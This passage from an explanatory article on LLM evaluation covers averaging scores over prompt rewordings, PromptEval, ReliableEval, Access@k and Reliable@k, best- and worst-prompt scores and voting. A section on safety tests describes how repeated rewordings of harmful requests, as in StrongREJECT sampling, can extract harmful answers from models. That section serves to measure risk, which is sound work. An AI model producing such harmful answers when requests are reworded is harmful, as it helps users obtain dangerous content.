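Averaging over reformulations helps more when comparing two models on the same items than when scoring one model. Suppose each model has σ_B² = 0.128 and σ_W² = 0.032, so ρ is 0.8, and the two models' orbit averages have a correlation of 0.8. The difference between their scores then has a between-item variance of 2 × 0.128 × 0.2 = 0.0512. Wording effects add 2 × 0.032 = 0.064 if they are unrelated across the two models. In that case, averaging over forms can cut the standard error of the difference by up to 33%, compared with 11% for one model's score.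 At the earlier prices, the best number of forms per item, k, rises from 10 to about 16, even though each form now takes two calls.

By Miller's sample-size formula, an evaluator in the same example needs about 1,005 questions with one form each, or 502 with ten forms each, to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time. Using ten forms halves the number of questions but takes five times as many model calls.

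If wording affects both models alike, some of the 0.064 also cancels, but only if the evaluator uses the same forms of each item for both models.

### Methods that economise on calls

Running 100 templates on all of MMLU would take about 1.4 million calls. PromptEval, a method that Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimates how the model's score varies across the templates from a small fraction of those calls. It has four steps:

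1. Choose which combinations of template and question to run, so that each template gets about the same number of questions and each question about the same number of templates.
2. Fit a model in which the chance of a right answer depends on the template's quality θ minus the question's difficulty β, through the formula 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)).
3. Use the fitted model to predict the results of the combinations that were not run.
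4. Combine the observed and predicted results into an average score for each template.

Maia Polo and colleagues could accurately estimate quantiles of the scores across templates, such as the median and a score near the bottom of the range, with as many model calls as two ordinary runs of MMLU. This is 2% of the calls needed to run every template on every question.

The basic formula, known in educational testing as the Rasch model, assumes that a better template raises the chance of success on every question, so it can't represent templates that help on some questions and hurt on others. The method also needs templates that apply to the whole benchmark, because paraphrases written for individual questions have no common θ to estimate. An evaluator who wants only the average over templates doesn't need the fitted model, because the simple mean of a balanced random sample is unbiased.

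In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate how many random variations of the prompts are enough. The evaluator first runs a reference model on 100 variations and treats their average score as the true value, then finds the smallest number of variations whose average almost always falls within a chosen margin of it. Lior and colleagues suggest a margin of 1 point and a 10% chance of exceeding it. Their procedure is a little stricter, because it uses the 95th percentile of the absolute error and so allows only a 5% chance.

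The method does not assume anything about how templates and questions interact, but it does assume that all variations are equally likely and that the reference model is at least as variable as the models under test. Lior and colleagues found that the number of variations needed differed between models on the same benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B needed more than the larger Llama-3.3-70B, so the small model's number was a safe upper limit for the large one. This provides some support for using a cheap reference model, though both models are from the Llama family. Their reference runs, with Llama-3.3-70B, cost $420, compared with $60 to $100 for each commercial model they tested.

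Treating the average over 100 variations as the true score also makes the required number of variations too small when scores vary a lot. A subset of 50 contains half of the variations it is compared with, so its average is bound to be close to theirs. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across variations, the procedure gives about 50, but estimating the average over all possible variations with the same precision takes 97 independent draws. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the procedure gives 14, and 16 draws are needed.

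On MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, Lior and colleagues used the same questions for every prompt variation, so the 1-point margin covers only the error from the prompts. At 50% accuracy and ρ = 0.8, generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions would have a standard error of about 3.2 points, even with unlimited variations.

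## When is the average the wrong summary?

The variance and bias results apply to a model's mean score. An evaluator may instead want to know whether the model ever fails on a question, or whether it can answer the question at all, and the mean doesn't contain that information.

Suppose model A answers half the items correctly in every form and the other half incorrectly in every form, while model B has a 50% chance of success on every form of every item. Both have a mean of 0.5. With five forms of each item, A succeeds at least once on 50% of items and succeeds all five times on those same items. B succeeds at least once on 97% of items and all five times on 3%.

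Averaging scores and then applying a threshold generally gives a different result from applying the threshold first. Suppose an evaluator averages each item's score over many forms and counts the item as solved if the average is at least 0.6. A then solves 50% of the items and B solves none, although their means are equal. The order also matters for maxima, minima and majority votes, and the guarantee that averaging adds no bias does not cover any of these operations.

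### At least one success, or all successes

Faghih and colleagues call the full set of a model's accessibilities, one per item, its *accessibility profile*. Writing a for an item's accessibility (the model's chance of success on a random form), they define two summaries for k independently drawn forms:

- Access@k = E[1 − (1 − a)^k], the chance that at least one form succeeds.
- Reliable@k = E[a^k], the chance that all k succeed.

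At k = 1, Reliable@k (the probability of succeeding on all k reformulations) and the probability of succeeding on at least one both equal the mean. At k = 2, they add up to twice the mean, and Reliable@2 equals the squared mean plus σ_B², the variance between items. If two models have the same mean, the one with more variance between items is therefore more likely to succeed on both reformulations and less likely to succeed on at least one.

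In practice the evaluator sees c successes among m forms. Raising c/m to the power k overestimates Reliable@k on average. Faghih and colleagues instead use the share of all possible sets of k tested forms in which every form succeeded, which is unbiased. Writing C(m, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from m, the estimators are

Reliable@k: C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Access@k: 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k).

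If a model succeeds on five of seven forms, only one of the 21 possible sets of five contains no failure, so the estimate of Reliable@5 is 0.048. The naive estimate, (5/7)⁵, is 0.186. The estimate of Access@5 is 1, because every set of five contains a success. Estimating Reliable@k or Access@k this way requires at least k forms per item.

Faghih and colleagues also prove when the two measures must favour different models. For each level τ from 0 to 1, they plot the share of items with an accessibility of at least τ. The area under this curve is the mean accessibility. If two models have equal means and their curves cross once, the model whose curve is higher to the right of the crossing does at least as well on Reliable@k, and no better on Access@k, for every k. This is because a^k is convex, so a wider spread of accessibilities with the same mean tends to raise its average, while 1 − (1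 − a)^k is concave, so a wider spread tends to lower its average. In the opening example, A's curve is flat at 50%, while B's stays at 100% up to τ = 0.5 and then drops to zero.

Across five benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models whose means differed by at most 2 points. Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the two models in opposite orders in 62 of them (53%). Some reversals are expected when means are this close, because at k = 2 two models with exactly equal means always rank in opposite orders unless they tie. The size of the disagreement is more informative, and only 11 pairs differed by more than 2 points on both measures. In the largest case, on MMLU, LLaMA-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead of LLaMA-3.1 8B in Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind in Access@5, although their means were within 0.1 points of each other.

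Requiring every attempt to succeed also separates current models with high averages. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model succeeds on all 16 attempts at a family, four on each of its four prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of single attempts correctly and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 91.2%. They succeeded on all 16 attempts for 92.4% and 63.0% of families, respectively, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 29.4. If failures had been independent, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored only about 70% on this measure, so its failures cluster on particular prompts. However, the prompts in a family can have different correct answers, so these scores measure consistency on similar tasks rather than on rewordings of one question.

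### The best and the worst prompt

The choice between summaries goes back to early work on evaluation with several prompts. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues proposed different metrics for different users:

- *Maximum performance* is the model's score with its best instruction template, for developers who will build one fixed template into a product.
- *Average performance* is the mean over templates, for developers reporting on a new model.
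- The *combined performance score* is the maximum multiplied by "saturation", which is 1 minus the gap between the maximum and the average. It is for choosing a model to serve many applications.

On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest maximum, 0.74, but their averages were only 0.17 and 0.15. Falcon's saturation was therefore 0.43, and its combined score was about 0.32.

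The best score among many templates is partly luck. Mizrahi and colleagues tested roughly 200 paraphrases per task on 100 samples each. If a model had a 50% chance of success on every sample with every template, the best of 200 templates would score about 64%. They advise developers to recheck the chosen template on new samples, which removes this bias.

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, compared different wordings of single requests rather than of whole tasks. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request, corrected them by hand, and scored models by their estimated chance of beating GPT-4 Turbo's response. Llama-2-70b-chat averaged 29.2% over the original requests and their paraphrases, but it scored 9.4% on the worst wording of each request and 54.9% on the best.

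These per-request extremes are much wider than extremes over templates, because a different wording can be best for each request. Reaching the 54.9% would require knowing in advance which wording will work. The worst wordings are also hard to predict. Hardly any were the worst for every model, and when Cao and colleagues asked models to choose between their own best and worst wordings, the most successful model was right only 59% of the time. To find the worst case, an evaluator therefore has to run the wordings on the model being tested.

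### Voting tests a different system

A vote combines a model's answers before scoring, whereas an average combines the scores. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the common form of voting, in which a model answers a question several times and returns its most frequent answer.

In *Paraphrase and Solve*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) collected 40 answers from GPT-3.5-turbo to each of 300 GSM8K questions and scored the most frequent answer. It was right 76.3% of the time when all 40 answers came from the original wording, 72.2% when they all came from one paraphrase, and 79.3% when five came from each of eight paraphrases. Averaging the scores of separate paraphrases would have given about 72%, below the score on the original wording, while voting across paraphrases gave a score above it. The 79.3% isn't comparable with a leaderboard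 score from single answers, because it measures a system that rewrites each question and makes 40 calls to answer it.

Voting pushes the chance of success on an item towards 1 if the right answer is the model's most common one, and towards 0 if it isn't. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured both effects with 64 answers to one fixed prompt for each of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. Voting lowered Qwen2.5-7B's chance of success on 56.6% of the questions, yet its overall accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9%, because the gains on the other questions were larger.

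Combining wordings can also lower a model's score. Cao and colleagues had models average their next-word probabilities over all eleven wordings as they wrote. Llama-2-70b-chat scored 31.4% this way, above its average of 29.2%, but Llama-2-13b-chat fell from 24.0% to 17.3%. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025), a majority vote over several interpretations of a question usually came close to the best single interpretation or beat it, but not for the untuned Llama models on medical questions.

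An evaluator can report both the mean accuracy over reformulations and the accuracy of a vote across them. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) does this with eight presentations of each item and treats the difference as the gain from combining answers. It also includes a vote over eight repeats of the original order, which shows how much of that gain comes from extra calls alone.

### Rare failures in safety tests

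Suppose one model gives a harmful answer to 1% of the wordings of every dangerous request, while another gives a harmful answer to every wording of 1% of the requests and to no wording of the rest. Both have a mean failure rate of 1%, so they are equally risky for people who each ask once. But someone who tries 100 wordings of a single request will get a harmful answer from the first model about 63% of the time, and from the second only 1% of the time. The mean doesn't show this difference. It also gives a catastrophic answer the same weight as a mildly inappropriate one, unless the scoring separates them.

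*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) shows that the mean failure rate can stay nearly constant while repeated sampling reveals failures on more requests. In the study, a model received 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without a safety prompt. Increasing the number of answers per request from five to 25 raised the failure rate only from 5.9% to 6.2%, but the number of requests with at least one failure rose from 36 to 57.

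Some of that rise could come from grading errors, which accumulate in the same way. An automatic grader that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers would flag at least one of 25 safe answers for 22% of requests. Someone should therefore read the flagged answers before reporting how many requests can break a model.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, argues that tests with three or fewer answers per prompt substantially underestimate risk. This is true if risk means the chance that a prompt ever produces a failure. But the average failure rate has the same expected value however many answers the evaluator collects, so a small test measures it imprecisely but without bias.

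The worst case is hard to measure because evaluations use hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models receive billions, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate each test query's chance of producing a given behaviour, then use the highest of these chances to predict the highest chance in a larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The highest chance grows with the number of queries, so a claim about the worst case is hard to interpret unless it gives that number.

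### Matching the summary to the purpose

| What the evaluator wants to know | Suitable summary |
|---|---|
| Which model does better on varied wordings? | Mean, with the same forms for both models |
| How often does a user who asks once get a right answer? | Mean, over forms that resemble users' requests |
| How often does a user succeed within k rewordings? | Access@k |
| How often do k people who ask the same thing in different words all get a right answer? | Reliable@k |
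| How badly can wording hurt? | Worst score on each item, with the number of forms tried |
| How well can the model do with a carefully chosen prompt? | Score of the best template on new items |

Access@k suits cases where someone can recognise a right answer, for example by running a program's tests. Faghih and colleagues recommend Reliable@k where errors may go unnoticed. The number of attempts needed also depends on the whole profile, because an item with accessibility a takes 1/a attempts on average. On the tool-use benchmark BFCL, Qwen-3 1.7B and GPT-5.4-Mini had nearly equal means, but Qwen needed 1.92 attempts per solvable item and GPT-5.4-Mini needed 1.50.

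Access@k is a poor measure of knowledge on multiple-choice tests because it rewards guessing. A model that guesses afresh on each form of a four-option question has an Access@5 of 76%. Reliable@k applies to repeated requests for the same thing. If a user asks k unrelated questions, the chance that every answer is right depends only on the mean and equals the mean raised to the power k.

### The case for the mean

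If the target is the average score across wordings, the mean is an unbiased estimate even with one randomly chosen wording per item. Estimates of the best and worst scores, however, depend on how many wordings the evaluator tried. Cao and colleagues calculated these extremes for Llama-2-70b-chat over every possible subset of eleven wordings. The table gives the average results in percent.

| Forms tried | Worst | Mean | Best |
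|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 29.2 | 37.3 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 29.2 | 47.6 |
| 11 | 9.4 | 29.2 | 54.9 |

Cao and colleagues say that the best and worst scores converge quickly, but the eleventh wording still lowered the worst score by 0.55 points, half as much as the sixth did. Evaluators who try different numbers of wordings can't compare their best or worst scores. Access@k and Reliable@k avoid this problem only if both evaluators use the same k.

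Faulty paraphrases also lower the stricter measures more than they lower the mean. If 2% of forms no longer match the answer key, the mean falls by at most 2% of its value, but Reliable@5 can fall by almost 10%, because one bad form among five is enough to fail the item.

The mean is also easier to estimate when the number of prompts is limited. Faghih and colleagues simulated evaluations that used no more prompts than one ordinary run, and counted an estimate as successful if it fell within 5 points of the full result at least 95% of the time. With two forms of half the items, estimates of the mean, Access@2 and Reliable@2 all succeeded for every model on the four largest benchmarks. With three forms of a third of the items on MMLU, estimates of the mean still succeeded for every model, while those of Access@3 succeeded for 60% of models and those of Reliable@3 for 30%.
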